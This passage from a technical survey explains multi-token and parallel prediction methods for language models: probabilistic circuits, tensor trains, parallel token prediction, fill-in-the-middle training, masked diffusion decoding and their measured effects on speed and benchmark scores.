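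Doubling the window barely helps independent predictions, but the deeper circuits can use the extra length. The hidden Markov model gets the most bytes accepted but is slower than independent predictions, because each cycle of drafting and checking takes 42 milliseconds, compared with 35 for the tree.

Training a small adapter on the last layer of the trunk, used only for drafting, improved the drafts further. With this adapter, the tree with a 16-byte window accepted 7.36 bytes per check and produced 203 bytes per second. That is 5.15 times as fast as generating one byte at a time and 1.17 times as fast as the best independent model with the same amount of additional training. Most of the speedup comes from predicting many bytes at once, since the independent model was already 4.4 times as fast as byte-by-byte generation.

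With greedy decoding, independent predictions were faster. With an eight-byte window, they produced 235 bytes per second, compared with 217 for the mixture and 220 for the tree. With a 16-byte window, the tree accepted more bytes, 8.26 compared with 7.75, but the independent model was still faster because each cycle took less time. Grivas and colleagues suggest that this is because EvaByte's pretraining favours independent heads, and because greedy decoding needs only the most likely bytes, not the full distribution. Their results for a byte-level version of Llama 3.2 3B, which had no multi-token pretraining, fit the first explanation. In that model, the tree was faster even with greedy decoding, by about 13% when each design used its best window and adapter.

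All these measurements are for one user at a time and English text. Applying the circuits to word pieces is difficult because each component needs its own logits during training. The number of logits is

$$\text{context length} \times n \times V \times r$$

For a context of 8,192 tokens, n = 8 and r = 32, the logits take 2.5 gigabytes with EvaByte's vocabulary, 250 gigabytes with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 1 terabyte with one of 128,000. The researchers expect an 80-gigabyte GPU to run out of memory with more than about four components. They propose training on only some of the windows or sharing unembedding matrices between components. Fused kernels could in principle also help, but the amount of arithmetic would still grow with r.

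### Tensor trains in diffusion models

Kim and Sung (2026), in *Tensor-Train Joint Modeling for Few-Step Masked Diffusion*, use another compact form. Their work concerns masked diffusion models, so the results don't carry over directly to models that write from left to right. A tensor train assigns an r-by-r matrix to every possible token at every position. The probability of a sequence is a product of the matrices for its tokens:

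$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathbf{1}^{\top} G_1(x_1)\,G_2(x_2)\cdots G_n(x_n)\,\mathbf{1}$$

where **1** is a vector of ones. If the matrix entries are non-negative, each matrix gives the probabilities of producing that token while moving from one hidden state to another, much as in a hidden Markov model. The required rank depends on how much the tokens before a given point reveal about those after it. It can stay small in a long text if most dependencies are between neighbours.

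Kim and Sung prove that for a sequence of N independent pairs, where both tokens in a pair are the same random bit, a mixture needs 2^N components but a tensor train needs only rank 2. However, a tensor train of rank r has r² numbers for each token at each position, so a fair comparison would be between a rank-4 tensor train and a mixture of 16 components.

They made this comparison by adding each form to existing diffusion models and generating passages of 1,024 tokens in eight steps, or 128 tokens per step. They judged the text by its perplexity under GPT-2. For a model called VADD, perplexity fell from 332 to 299 with the mixture and to 223 with the tensor train, a reduction of 32.7%. For another model, only the tensor train helped. The tensor train added less than 2% to VADD's sampling time at 128 steps. The text also became slightly less varied, which by itself tends to lower this kind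 of perplexity, so the gain in quality may be smaller than 32.7% suggests.

### Making the randomness an input

In mixtures, circuits and tensor trains, r limits the dependencies the model can represent. *Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models* (Draxler, Will and colleagues, 2025) avoids this limit by changing where the randomness enters.

To sample a token, a program normally draws a random number u between 0 and 1 after the model has computed its probabilities. It gives each token a segment of this interval as long as the token's probability and picks the token whose segment contains u, so the choice is no longer random once u is known. In the example from Jurafsky and Martin, "all" covers 0 to 0.44, "the" covers 0.44 to 0.77, "your" covers 0.77 to 0.92 and "that" covers the rest, so if u is 0.6, the next token is "the".

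Parallel Token Prediction draws one such number for every future position in advance and gives them all to the model. From the text and u₁, the model can in principle work out the first token, and with it the probabilities for the second. Then u₂ determines the second token, and so on. The first theorem states that every future token is a deterministic function of the text and the random numbers up to its position:

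$$x_{t+k} = f(x_{\le t};\,u_1,\dots,u_k)$$

If u₁ selects "New", the prediction for the second position also takes u₁ as an input, so it can choose "York". Copying a random token is also simple, because the second position can use u₁ to find the same token, whereas a mixture would need V components.

The second theorem covers a version in which the prediction for position k does not receive u_k. The earlier random numbers still determine the earlier tokens, so this version can output the ordinary next-token probabilities:

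$$p(x_{t+k}\mid x_{\le t},u_1,\dots,u_{k-1}) = p(x_{t+k}\mid x_{\le t+k-1})$$

The program then uses u_k to pick the token from these probabilities. This version is useful for measuring the model's uncertainty or for training it without an existing model as a teacher.

Both theorems show that a suitable function exists, but not that a network of a given size can compute it in one pass. The proofs involve computing the tokens one after another, which parallel prediction is meant to avoid. A model with a fixed number of layers has to do the work of several ordinary passes in one, and Draxler and colleagues acknowledge that limited capacity restricts how many tokens it can coordinate. This limit depends on the size of the model, whereas separate predictions miss the dependencies between tokens however large the model is.

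The main training method uses an ordinary model as a teacher. The teacher generates a text, and for each token the program draws a random number from the segment that the teacher's probabilities assign to that token. The new model receives the beginning of the text followed by these numbers and learns to output the remaining tokens. During generation, the teacher checks each draft token by applying the same random number to its own probabilities and comparing the resulting token with the draft.

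In one coding example, about 60% of the pairs produced by separate predictions were mismatched, such as "def numpy", compared with fewer than 1% when the random numbers were used as inputs. The average gain in drafting was smaller. On programming problems, a 1.1-billion-parameter model produced 7.0 tokens per check with the random numbers and 6.2 with uninformative placeholders, counting the token that the teacher supplies. Code probably contains many stretches predictable enough for separate predictions to agree without the random numbers.

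Draxler and colleagues also adapted Vicuna-7B, a chat model, and tested it on six kinds of tasks. The adapted model generated text 2.40 times as fast as ordinary decoding, compared with 2.29 for EAGLE-2 and 1.79 for Medusa, though it was slower than EAGLE-2 at answering questions. It produced 4.21 tokens per check when drafting and checking ran in separate passes, and 2.89 with the faster procedure, which does both in the same pass.

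Training without a teacher is slow because the segments depend on the model's own predictions, so the program has to find a random number for the first token before it can compute the segments for the second. Draxler and colleagues tried this only on sequences of taxi pick-ups in 25 areas of New York. Their model reached a perplexity of 19.88, compared with 19.81 for an ordinary model. Guessing uniformly would give 25, so these sequences contain little structure to learn.

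### Parallel Language Models

Draxler, Geyer and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding*, remove this obstacle by training one network in two roles. In the first, called the encoder, it is an ordinary next-token model. In the second, the decoder, it predicts a block of 16 tokens at once. The random inputs are now codes drawn from a fixed set of 512. Training on a passage works as follows:

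1. The encoder reads the true text and computes next-token probabilities at every position in parallel.
2. At each position, every token receives a share of the 512 codes that matches its probability.
3. The program picks a code at random from the share of the true token.
4. The decoder receives the text before a block and the codes for the block, and learns to recover its 16 tokens.

During generation there is no true text to encode, so the program draws the codes uniformly at random, and the decoder turns them into tokens.

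The exact probability of a block would require a sum over 512¹⁶, or about 10⁴³, combinations of codes. A variational bound replaces this sum with an average over the codes that the encoder proposes. If q is the distribution of these codes and p(u) the uniform distribution used in generation, then, leaving out the text before the block,

$$-\log p(x) \le \mathbb{E}_{u\sim q}\left[\sum_i -\log p(x_i\mid u_{\le i})\right] + \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(u_i\mid x_{\le i})\,\|\,p(u_i)\big)$$

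The first sum is the decoder's loss when it recovers the tokens. The second is the ordinary next-token loss. For example, if "all" has a probability of 0.44, it receives about 225 of the 512 codes. Choosing uniformly among 225 codes instead of 512 gives a divergence of ln(512/225), or about 0.82, which matches −ln 0.44. If the decoder recovered every token with certainty, the bound would equal the loss of an ordinary model.

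The codes are random directions in the space of token embeddings. Each token gets codes that point in roughly the same direction as its embedding, so similar tokens have similar codes. But with only 512 codes, the model can't represent very small probabilities. Tokens outside the encoder's 128 most likely choices share one special code, so the decoder can't learn to tell them apart by their codes.

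Draxler and colleagues trained models with 80 million to 3 billion parameters. Because the two roles share the same weights, each has less capacity. According to the fitted scaling law, a model that decodes each training token once has the same next-token loss as an ordinary model with about 68% of its parameters. Decoding only half the tokens raises this to 81%, but the model then recovers fewer tokens in parallel. Larger models recover more, but the number grows slowly. Ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training text would increase the number of correct tokens beyond the first by a factor of about 1.6.

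When the encoder checked drafts strictly, the models produced 1.95 tokens per pass at 350 million parameters and 2.26 at 3 billion, far fewer than the 16 in a block. The paper's larger speedups rely on a relaxed check, which also keeps any draft to which the encoder assigns a high enough probability. Relaxing the check raised the number of accepted tokens by 46.5% on average in the fine-tuned models, but the output no longer follows the encoder's distribution exactly.

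With the relaxed check, the fine-tuned models with 1.3 billion parameters had these scores. The ratio β is the number of tokens encoded in training for each token decoded:

| Model | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Programming | Following instructions | Speed relative to ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.9 | 7.4 | 12.8 | 48.2 | 1 |
| β = 0.5 | 32.6 | 8.4 | 17.7 | 45.1 | 2.4–5.7 |
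| β = 1 | 29.4 | 7.2 | 10.4 | 45.7 | 2.5–7.8 |
| β = 2 | 29.5 | 8.4 | 15.8 | 48.1 | 2.3–5.2 |

The claim that these models match or exceed an ordinary one holds best for β = 2. The version with β = 1 scored lower on three of the four tests. The programming test, HumanEval, has only 164 problems, and the lowest and highest scores in that column differ by 12 problems. Speed is measured in questions answered per second, so a model can also gain speed by writing shorter answers.

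## Predicting distant tokens first and filling in the skipped ones

Every design described so far predicts the tokens of a window together or from left to right. A model could also predict the token at t+3 first and then fill in t+1 and t+2, which have to fit both the text before them and the token already predicted at t+3.

### The chain rule in any order

For two tokens, the chain rule holds in either direction:

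$$p(x_1,x_2) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2\mid x_1) = p(x_2)\,p(x_1\mid x_2)$$

Sampling the later token first therefore gives the same joint distribution as sampling left to right, provided that the later token is drawn from its exact marginal and the earlier token is then predicted conditional on it. The same holds for any number of positions sampled in any order, and Kim and Sung use this to sample from their tensor trains.

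Take the earlier example in which the next two words are "Los Angeles" with a probability of 0.4, and "New York" or "New Orleans" with 0.3 each. From left to right, the first word has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and the second adds 0.60 bits on average. In reverse, the second word has an entropy of 1.57 bits and leaves no doubt about the first. The total is 1.57 bits both ways. In general, if G is the gap and A the anchor,

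$$H(G) - H(G\mid A) = H(A) - H(A\mid G)$$

so an anchor makes the gap easier by exactly as much as skipping the gap makes the anchor harder. With a perfect model, no order has a lower total loss than another. The order can still change the result of greedy decoding. Starting with the second word, greedy decoding picks "Angeles" and then "Los", which is the most probable pair. From left to right it starts with "New" and misses that pair.

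Ordinary left-to-right models have no training for the second step. Position t attends only to earlier text, so the prediction for t+1 stays the same whatever anchor comes later, and mismatches such as "New Angeles" return. Bayes' rule does give the right probabilities:

$$p(x_1\mid x_2) = \frac{p(x_1)\,p(x_2\mid x_1)}{\sum_{x} p(x)\,p(x_2\mid x)}$$

But computing the sum requires the model's prediction after every candidate first token. A gap of m tokens has V^m possible fillings, where V is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the model would have to process 32,000 contexts for a gap of one token and about 1.02 billion for a gap of two.

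### Patterns and orders

Training a model to use later text avoids this sum but introduces a second kind of growth. Each of n positions can be known or unknown, which gives 2^n patterns, and there are n! orders in which to fill them all. A left-to-right model has one prediction task per position. A model that must predict any unknown position in any pattern has n·2^(n−1) tasks:

| Positions | Left-to-right tasks | Patterns | Any-pattern tasks | Orders |
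|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 24 |
| 8 | 8 | 256 | 1,024 | 40,320 |
| 16 | 16 | 65,536 | 524,288 | 2.1 × 10¹³ |
| 32 | 32 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | 2.6 × 10³⁵ |

These numbers do not depend on the vocabulary, and the output layer does not grow with them, because the model still outputs V logits per position. The growth is in the number of different tasks one set of weights has to handle. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah and colleagues, 2025) shows that the training loss of a masked diffusion model is a weighted sum over all these tasks.

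The number of possible orders is a problem mainly in reinforcement learning, which requires the probability of a finished text. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Flexibility Trap*, point out that a model that can choose any order can reach the same text of N tokens along up to N! paths. The text's probability is the sum over these paths, which is infeasible to compute, so existing training methods approximate it.

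### Leap multi-token prediction

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *L-MTP*, train parallel heads to predict tokens that are not next to each other. With four heads and a stride of two, the heads at position t predict t+1, t+3, t+5 and t+7. The method needs no extra heads for the skipped tokens, because the same four heads at position t−1 have already predicted t, t+2, t+4 and t+6. The program stores the trunk's vector from the previous position and interleaves the two sets of predictions:

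| Token | Predicted from | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| t+1 | t | 1 |
| t+2 | t−1 | 3 |
| t+3 | t | 3 |
| t+4 | t−1 | 5 |
| t+5 | t | 5 |
| t+6 | t−1 | 7 |
| t+7 | t | 7 |

For a stride of k, the prediction for the i-th future token is

$$p\big(x_{t+i}\mid x_{\le t-((i-1)\bmod k)}\big), \qquad i = 1,\dots,k(n-1)+1$$

The prediction for t+2 doesn't use the anchor at t+3, so this is not infilling. It doesn't use the token at t either. All seven predictions are marginals, so the full model has to check them. An alternative, which the paper calls forward decoding, takes the skipped tokens from the heads at t+1. Those predictions use one more token of text but still don't use the anchor.

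Leaping lets the heads predict more distant tokens, but with lower accuracy. Suppose the next token is always right and each further step ahead multiplies the accuracy by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.95, Liu and colleagues' formula for the expected number of correct tokens in a row gives 3.5 for four adjacent heads and 4.6 for four leaping heads. With a factor of 0.8, the adjacent heads do better, with 2.6 tokens against 2.3. The two methods break even at a factor of about 0.87. Liu and colleagues also found that the extra heads were less accurate on larger models of the same family, which makes leaping less attractive for those models.

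The experiments used six models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The prediction heads were first trained on text that each model had generated itself, and then the whole model was fine-tuned on 10,000 examples. Averaged over eight benchmarks, training the heads to skip tokens beat adjacent multi-token training on all six models and next-token training on five. The gains over next-token training were between 0.3 and 1.2 points, except on Gemma 3 12B, which gained 2.7 points, largely because its score on grade-school mathematics rose from 13.4 to 26.4. On three of the six models, however, the version without fine-tuning scored higher on average than all three trained versions.

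Liu and colleagues also applied leaping to Medusa's decoder. On grade-school mathematics, Vicuna 7B's speedup over ordinary decoding rose from 1.83 to 2.32 times, but on programming problems it rose only from 1.97 to 2.01 times.

### Moving the middle to the end

A left-to-right model can fill a gap if the later text comes first in its input. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, rearrange training documents to teach this:

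1. Cut a document at two random places into a prefix, a middle and a suffix.
2. Put a marker in front of each part and join them in the order prefix, suffix, middle.
3. Train on the result with the ordinary next-token loss, including a final marker that signals the end of the middle.

To fill a gap, the user supplies the prefix and suffix, and the model generates the middle from left to right until it produces the end marker. The model can condition each token of the middle on the prefix, the suffix and all earlier tokens of the middle, as the chain rule requires.

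Bavarian and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, up to 6.9 billion parameters, with half of the documents rearranged. Their loss on ordinary text matched that of models trained only on normal documents. In a separate test, rearranging 90% of documents did no harm either, but rearranging all of them did. They also tried teaching infilling through fine-tuning, after pretraining on 100 billion tokens without rearrangement. Only one of 16 fine-tuning setups caught up with a model that had learned infilling from the start, and it needed another 50 billion tokens.

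Their measurements also test whether later text makes a gap easier to fill. The loss on the middle was lower when the model had the suffix, as expected. But the loss on the whole document was higher in the rearranged format at every model size, because the loss on the suffix, which the model had to predict without the middle, rose by more than the loss on the middle fell. A perfect model would have the same total loss in either order. Some of the difference may come from the random cuts, which can fall inside a word. The higher loss on the suffix doesn't matter to a programmer who has already written it, since the model only has to predict the middle.

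Long gaps are much harder to fill than short ones. One model correctly filled 62% of single-line gaps in short Python programs, but only 31% of multi-line gaps. Training also has to include the right kind of gap. A model trained only on gaps cut between lines solved 1.5% of tasks with gaps cut at arbitrary characters, while a model trained on that kind of gap solved 32%.

The rearranged format suits base models, which simply continue text. *From Completion to Editing* (2026) notes that chat models have to follow conversation formats and trains them to fill gaps by writing search-and-replace edits instead.

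### Knowing when to stop

Models often write a plausible middle that never joins the suffix. Benchmarks often hide this failure by trimming the output, for example to the number of lines in the correct answer. *Planning-Aware Code Infilling via Horizon-Length Prediction* (Ding, Ding et al., 2024) found that without such trimming, the average score of a 1.3-billion-parameter code model fell from 52.9% to 47.7%.

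Horizon-length prediction trains the model to estimate how much of the gap remains. If the middle has M tokens, the target after token t is

$$y_t = \frac{M-t}{M}$$

In a five-token gap, the targets are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. A single row of weights w turns the trunk's vector into this estimate, and the extra loss is the absolute error, with a weight of 0.1:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + 0.1\sum_{t=1}^{M}\left|\sigma(w^{\top}h_t) - y_t\right|$$

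The function σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. Looking ahead to the end of the gap, however far away it is, takes one number instead of V logits per position. The target is a fraction, so it gives little information about the absolute length. It is 0.5 halfway through both a ten-token gap and a thousand-token gap, and close to 1 at the start of any long gap.

Ding and colleagues continued the pretraining of four code models with and without the extra loss, and compared them without any trimming. The extra loss raised average scores on a benchmark of 17,720 gaps by 0.5 to 2.3 points, which is between a quarter and a little over half of the gain from trimming. On a test that required code from other files, exact matches rose from 18.8% to 23.3% for the model that gained most. When the models tried to repair 313 real bugs in Java programs by filling in the faulty section, each fixed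 one to six more with the extra loss. The extra weights are unnecessary after training, so generation takes no longer.

Models that fill a fixed set of blank positions have a harder version of this problem, because the number of blanks must be set in advance. Several methods address this for diffusion language models. *DreamOn* (2026) adds an expand token that makes room for more text and a delete token that removes a position. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to use these tokens took about five hours on eight GPUs. *Diffusion LMs Can Approximate Optimal Infilling Lengths Implicitly* (2026) estimates the right length from the model's existing predictions. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026) always leaves 64 blanks and keeps the first line of the result, which works only for single-line gaps.

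### Training on shuffled text

Fill-in-the-middle training teaches a model to fill one kind of gap. XLNet, a 2019 language model, went further by learning to predict the tokens of a text in random orders. *σ-GPTs* (Pannatier, Courdier and Fleuret, 2024) does this with a nearly unchanged left-to-right model. It shuffles each training text and, at every step, gives the model a token, its original position and the position of the token to predict next. The model needs that last position because the next token in the shuffled text can come from anywhere in the original. To fill gaps, the user puts the known tokens first and then asks for the missing positions in any order.

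The model can also fill several gaps at a time. It samples a candidate for each missing position separately, then arranges the candidates in several random orders and computes the probability of each given those before it. In each order, it accepts a candidate with probability min(1, q/p), where p is the candidate's probability when predicted separately and q is its probability given the earlier candidates. It keeps the order with the most acceptances before the first rejection. A mismatched pair such as "New Angeles" would be rejected at whichever word is checked second.

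Training on random orders made models much worse at left-to-right prediction. A model with 345 million parameters trained this way reached a left-to-right perplexity of 30.43 on web text, compared with 18.14 for an ordinary model, and neither more training nor a larger model closed the gap. Starting with half of the texts in normal order and gradually shuffling more of them reduced the perplexity to 18.64. This is the lowest value during training, so the model may have reached it before all the texts were in random order. On a smaller dataset, the same schedule gave a lower perplexity than ordinary training, 16.69 compared with 20.30.

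Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Models Rival Diffusion Models at ANY-ORDER Generation*, divide the positions into groups and predict one group at a time:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_N) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(x_{G_k}\mid x_{G_1},\dots,x_{G_{k-1}})$$

In one example, the model starts with positions 1 to 3, then predicts 5 and 6, and fills in 4 last. It uses two streams of vectors, as XLNet does, to prevent a position from using its own token as input. One stream holds the content of the known tokens, and the other, which attends only to earlier groups, makes the predictions.

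Training starts from a trained left-to-right model, first enlarges the groups from one token to four, and then draws their members from random positions. Du and colleagues report better results than diffusion-based models on question answering, commonsense reasoning and story infilling, with much less training data. They say the tokens in a group are predicted jointly, but the formula for the output layer predicts each one separately, so tokens in the same group can still be mismatched.

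### Masked diffusion as repeated infilling

Masked diffusion models are now the largest models that can fill positions in any order. To train one, the program draws a masking rate r between 0 and 1 for each text, hides each token with probability r, and has the model predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. It weights the loss by 1/r, which compensates for the small number of hidden tokens when r is low. Generation starts with every new position hidden:

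1. Predict a distribution for each hidden position, all in one pass.
2. Choose some of these positions and fix a token at each.
3. Repeat with the new tokens as part of the visible text.

A model that fixes one token per pass applies the chain rule in an arbitrary order, while one that fixes all of them in the first pass predicts each token separately. Fixing an intermediate number per pass is a compromise between speed and coherence. Song and Zhou suggest fixing only a few tokens at first and more later, once the remaining ones are closer to conditionally independent. This is supported by Asadov and colleagues' measurements, in which conditioning on later text reduced the average total correlation of a four-token gap from about 5 bits to less than 2.

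A decoder can choose which positions to fill at random, but most choose those where the model is most confident. *From Interface to Inference* (2026) calls the choice of positions central to performance and notes that some decoders deliberately favour positions on the left. Many decoders also divide the text into blocks and finish one before starting the next. The usual block size is 32 tokens among the recent models listed in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), including the 100-billion-parameter LLaDA2.0, though some use blocks of 16 or 4. An anchor in a 32-token block can be at most 31 tokens ahead of the first gap.

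Predicting distant tokens first and filling in the skipped ones can save many passes. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that combines left-to-right and diffusion training and generates about six times as many tokens per pass as an ordinary model of comparable accuracy.

Diffusion language models pretrained to predict tokens in any order may still be poor at filling some gaps after fine-tuning. Fujinuma and Sakaguchi (2026), in *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models*, found that these models were poor at filling in missing parts of a prompt because the usual fine-tuning hides tokens only in the response. When they hid tokens in both the prompt and the response during fine-tuning, the models could write prompt templates that matched or beat those written by hand.

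### When an anchor helps

An anchor helps predict the skipped tokens only if they depend on each other. Knowing that a token is "York" nearly determines the word before it, but knowing that there is a comma three tokens ahead helps little. Informative anchors also tend to be hard to predict. Cui, Shi and colleagues (2026) observe in *AdaMTP* that a model's uncertainty usually falls towards the end of a phrase and jumps where a new one begins. They train extra heads only on targets up to such a jump, which raised average benchmark scores by 0.9 to 1.6 points compared with a fixed lookahead. This fits the view that tokens beyond the boundary are too uncertain to be useful targets. Anchors within a phrase are more reliable, but the skipped tokens there are often easy to predict anyway.

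An anchor can make the gap harder to compute even when it removes all uncertainty about what belongs there. If a text lists two large primes followed by their product, a model that writes from left to right only has to multiply the primes, while a model that starts with the product has to factor it. Kim and colleagues make the same point with cryptographic hash functions. They also construct less artificial examples in which a substantial share of the gaps can't be filled efficiently if a conjecture from statistical physics holds. The effect is milder on real text, where a masked diffusion model's loss was 3.17 per token from left to right and 3.25 in random order, a difference of about 8% in perplexity.

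Sudoku is a favourable case because each puzzle has some easy cells, and filling them makes others easier. Kim and colleagues' model solved fewer than 7% of puzzles when it filled cells in a random order, but about 90% when it chose the next cell according to its own confidence. With the confidence-based order, it solved more puzzles than left-to-right models that had seven times as many parameters and had been trained on a good solving order.

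The result is the opposite in mathematics and programming. Ni and colleagues found that confident-first decoding tends to postpone words such as "Therefore" and "Since", which set the direction of an argument. By the time the model fills in such a word, the text after it has already determined the choice. With a single attempt per problem, confident-first decoding often did as well as left-to-right decoding or better. But when LLaDA had 1,024 attempts at each problem in a programming benchmark, it solved 21.3% of the problems only when decoding left to right and 0.6% only when decoding confident-first.

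By the chain rule, changing the order of generation would not reduce variety if the model's conditional probabilities were exact. One likely cause of the loss is that the program samples a token at every hidden position but keeps only those with the highest probability. It therefore often discards a less likely connective and samples that position again after fixing more of the later text. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens, may also contribute. When Ni and colleagues used left-to-right order during reinforcement learning, the model reached 89.1% on grade-school mathematics and could still fill several positions at once afterwards.

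A wrong anchor is worse than an uninformative one. Suppose a model has to compute 17 × 24 and fixes the answer as 418 before writing the steps. Correct steps lead to 408, so the steps it fills in must either contain a mistake or contradict the answer. An anchor can also be the right word in the wrong place. If "Paris" is fixed at t+3, exactly two tokens must fill the gap before it, so "the beautiful city of" is too long at one token per word.

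In leap prediction, a bad anchor only wastes time, because the full model rejects it. A standard masked diffusion model never changes a token after filling it in, so it has to fit the rest of the text around the error.

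## Measured effects on model quality

To test whether extra targets improve a model, researchers train one model with them and one without, discard the extra heads, and have both models generate text one token at a time. A fair comparison is hard because the extra heads use parameters and computing time that the next-token model could have used elsewhere. Researchers account for these extra resources differently, which may explain some of their disagreements.

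### Programming problems

Gloeckle and colleagues ran the first large test. They trained models of six sizes on code and removed one layer from the trunk for each extra head, which kept the total number of parameters equal. These are the percentages of programming problems in MBPP and HumanEval that the models solved at the first attempt (pass@1):

| Parameters | Training tokens | MBPP, n = 1 | MBPP, n = 2 | MBPP, n = 4 | HumanEval, n = 1 | HumanEval, n = 2 | HumanEval, n = 4 |
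|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 91 billion | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 billion | 91 billion | 4.7 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 91 billion | 6.8 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| 3 billion | 91 billion | 11.1 | 11.8 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 210 billion | 23.9 | 24.7 | 26.0 | 12.8 | 13.2 | 13.8 |
| 13 billion | 210 billion | 26.0 | 30.5 | 30.5 | 14.1 | 15.2 | 15.8 |

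Training models to predict four tokens at once hurt the performance of the two smallest. At 13 billion parameters, it increased the number of problems solved by 17% on MBPP and 12% on HumanEval. These are relative increases, and the one on HumanEval amounts to only about three more solved problems.

Gloeckle and colleagues conclude that multi-token prediction becomes useful only at scale. In this experiment, though, the two largest models also saw more than twice as much data as the others. The extra data can't be the whole explanation, because the effect on MBPP also goes from a loss to a gain among the four smaller models, and rises from 2.1 to 4.5 points between the two larger ones.

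The other difference is depth. Without its extra heads, a model trained with n = 4 has three fewer layers than its next-token counterpart. That is 3 of 18 layers at 0.3 billion parameters but 3 of 40 at 13 billion, so the small models lost a larger share of their depth.

The same group varied the lookahead in 7-billion-parameter models trained on about 200 billion tokens of code. They added APPS, a harder set of problems, of which they used the introductory ones. Pass@100 is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 100 attempts:

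| Lookahead | MBPP, pass@1 | MBPP, pass@100 | HumanEval, pass@1 | HumanEval, pass@100 | APPS, pass@1 | APPS, pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 73.7 | 22.8 | 62.0 | 2.8 | 17.4 |
| 2 | 30.3 | 76.2 | 22.2 | 62.6 | 2.1 | 21.7 |
| 4 | 33.8 | 76.9 | 24.0 | 66.1 | 1.6 | 19.9 |
| 6 | 31.9 | 73.1 | 20.6 | 63.9 | 3.5 | 22.7 |
| 8 | 30.7 | 73.4 | 20.0 | 59.6 | 3.5 | 22.1 |

A lookahead of four was best on MBPP and HumanEval, and six was best on APPS. The n = 8 model had seven of its 32 layers removed, which may account for part of the decline after n = 4. The next-token model in this table scores much higher than the same-size model in the first. This may be partly because the researchers chose each model's sampling temperature for these runs by its test score. Scores from the two tables are therefore not directly comparable.

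The gain on HumanEval at the first attempt depends on the head design. Gloeckle and colleagues tried three other designs with n = 4, which scored between 20.9 and 21.9, below the next-token model's 22.8. Every design beat the next-token model on MBPP, and also on HumanEval with 100 attempts. The latter result suggests that the extra targets increased the variety of solutions more than they improved the first guess.

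Byte-level models gained the most. For models trained on 314 billion bytes of code, MBPP pass@1 rose from 19.3 with next-byte prediction to 32.3 with n = 8, then fell to 28.6 with n = 16 and 23.0 with n = 32. HumanEval scores followed the same pattern, at 18.1, 21.8, 20.4 and 17.2 for n = 1, 8, 16 and 32. These models used separate unembedding matrices instead of extra layers, so lost depth can't explain the decline beyond n = 8. The eight-byte model scored slightly higher on MBPP than the next-token word-piece model, which had trained on about 1.7 times as much text.

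The gain in MBPP pass@1 from four-token training was 3.8 points at 200 billion tokens and 2.4 points after 1 trillion tokens, or four passes over the data. In the longer run, four-token training scored 43.1 on MBPP pass@1, compared with 40.7 for next-token training. HumanEval pass@1 was nearly the same (31.6 compared with 31.7), HumanEval pass@100 was higher (86.2 compared with 83.0), and APPS pass@1 was lower (4.3 compared with 5.4). Because the longer run repeated its data, the effect of more training can't be separated from the effect of repetition.

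Adding multi-token targets to a finished next-token model did not work well. Gloeckle and colleagues continued training Llama 2 on 200 billion tokens of code. With three new layers as heads, the model scored higher on MBPP than with ordinary training (42.5 compared with 39.6) but lower on HumanEval (28.7 compared with 31.4). When existing layers served as the heads, both scores fell. The researchers suspect that the new loss disturbs the trained weights too much for the model to recover.

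Switching from multi-token training to next-token fine-tuning helped. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with four-token targets did best when fine-tuned with the ordinary next-token loss.

### Language and mathematics

Gloeckle and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 200 and 500 billion tokens of natural language. On six standard benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, the model trained to predict two tokens at once matched the next-token model, while the four-token model did slightly worse.

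"Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction" argues that multiple-choice tests are poor measures of a model's ability to write, and evaluates summarization instead. The models were fine-tuned on each of eight datasets, and their summaries were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. After 200 billion training tokens, the next-token model averaged 26.2, and two- and four-token training added 0.51 and 0.46 points. After 500 billion tokens, the gains were 0.28 and 0.31. The gains were small but appeared on most of the datasets.

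On GSM8K, however, where the model also has to write out its answers to mathematics problems, the two-token model was clearly ahead of the next-token model after 200 billion training tokens but behind it after 500 billion. The four-token model was worse at both points. So the weak results on language aren't confined to multiple-choice tests, and a gain early in training may not last.

### DeepSeek's extra module

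DeepSeek tested a single chained module (n = 2) on two mixture-of-experts models before training DeepSeek-V3. The small one had 15.7 billion parameters, used 2.4 billion per token, and was trained on 1.33 trillion tokens. The large one had 228.7 billion parameters, used 20.9 billion per token, and was trained on 540 billion tokens. At each size, DeepSeek compared a model trained with the module to an otherwise identical model trained without it. It removed the module for testing, so both models had the same depth.

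| Test | Small, n = 1 | Small, n = 2 | Large, n = 1 | Large, n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 20.7 | 26.8 | 44.5 | 53.7 |
| MBPP | 35.8 | 36.8 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| GSM8K | 25.4 | 31.4 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 10.7 | 12.6 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 50.0 | 53.3 | 67.5 | 66.6 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 39.2 | 41.3 | 68.5 | 70.6 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 56.9 | 57.7 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
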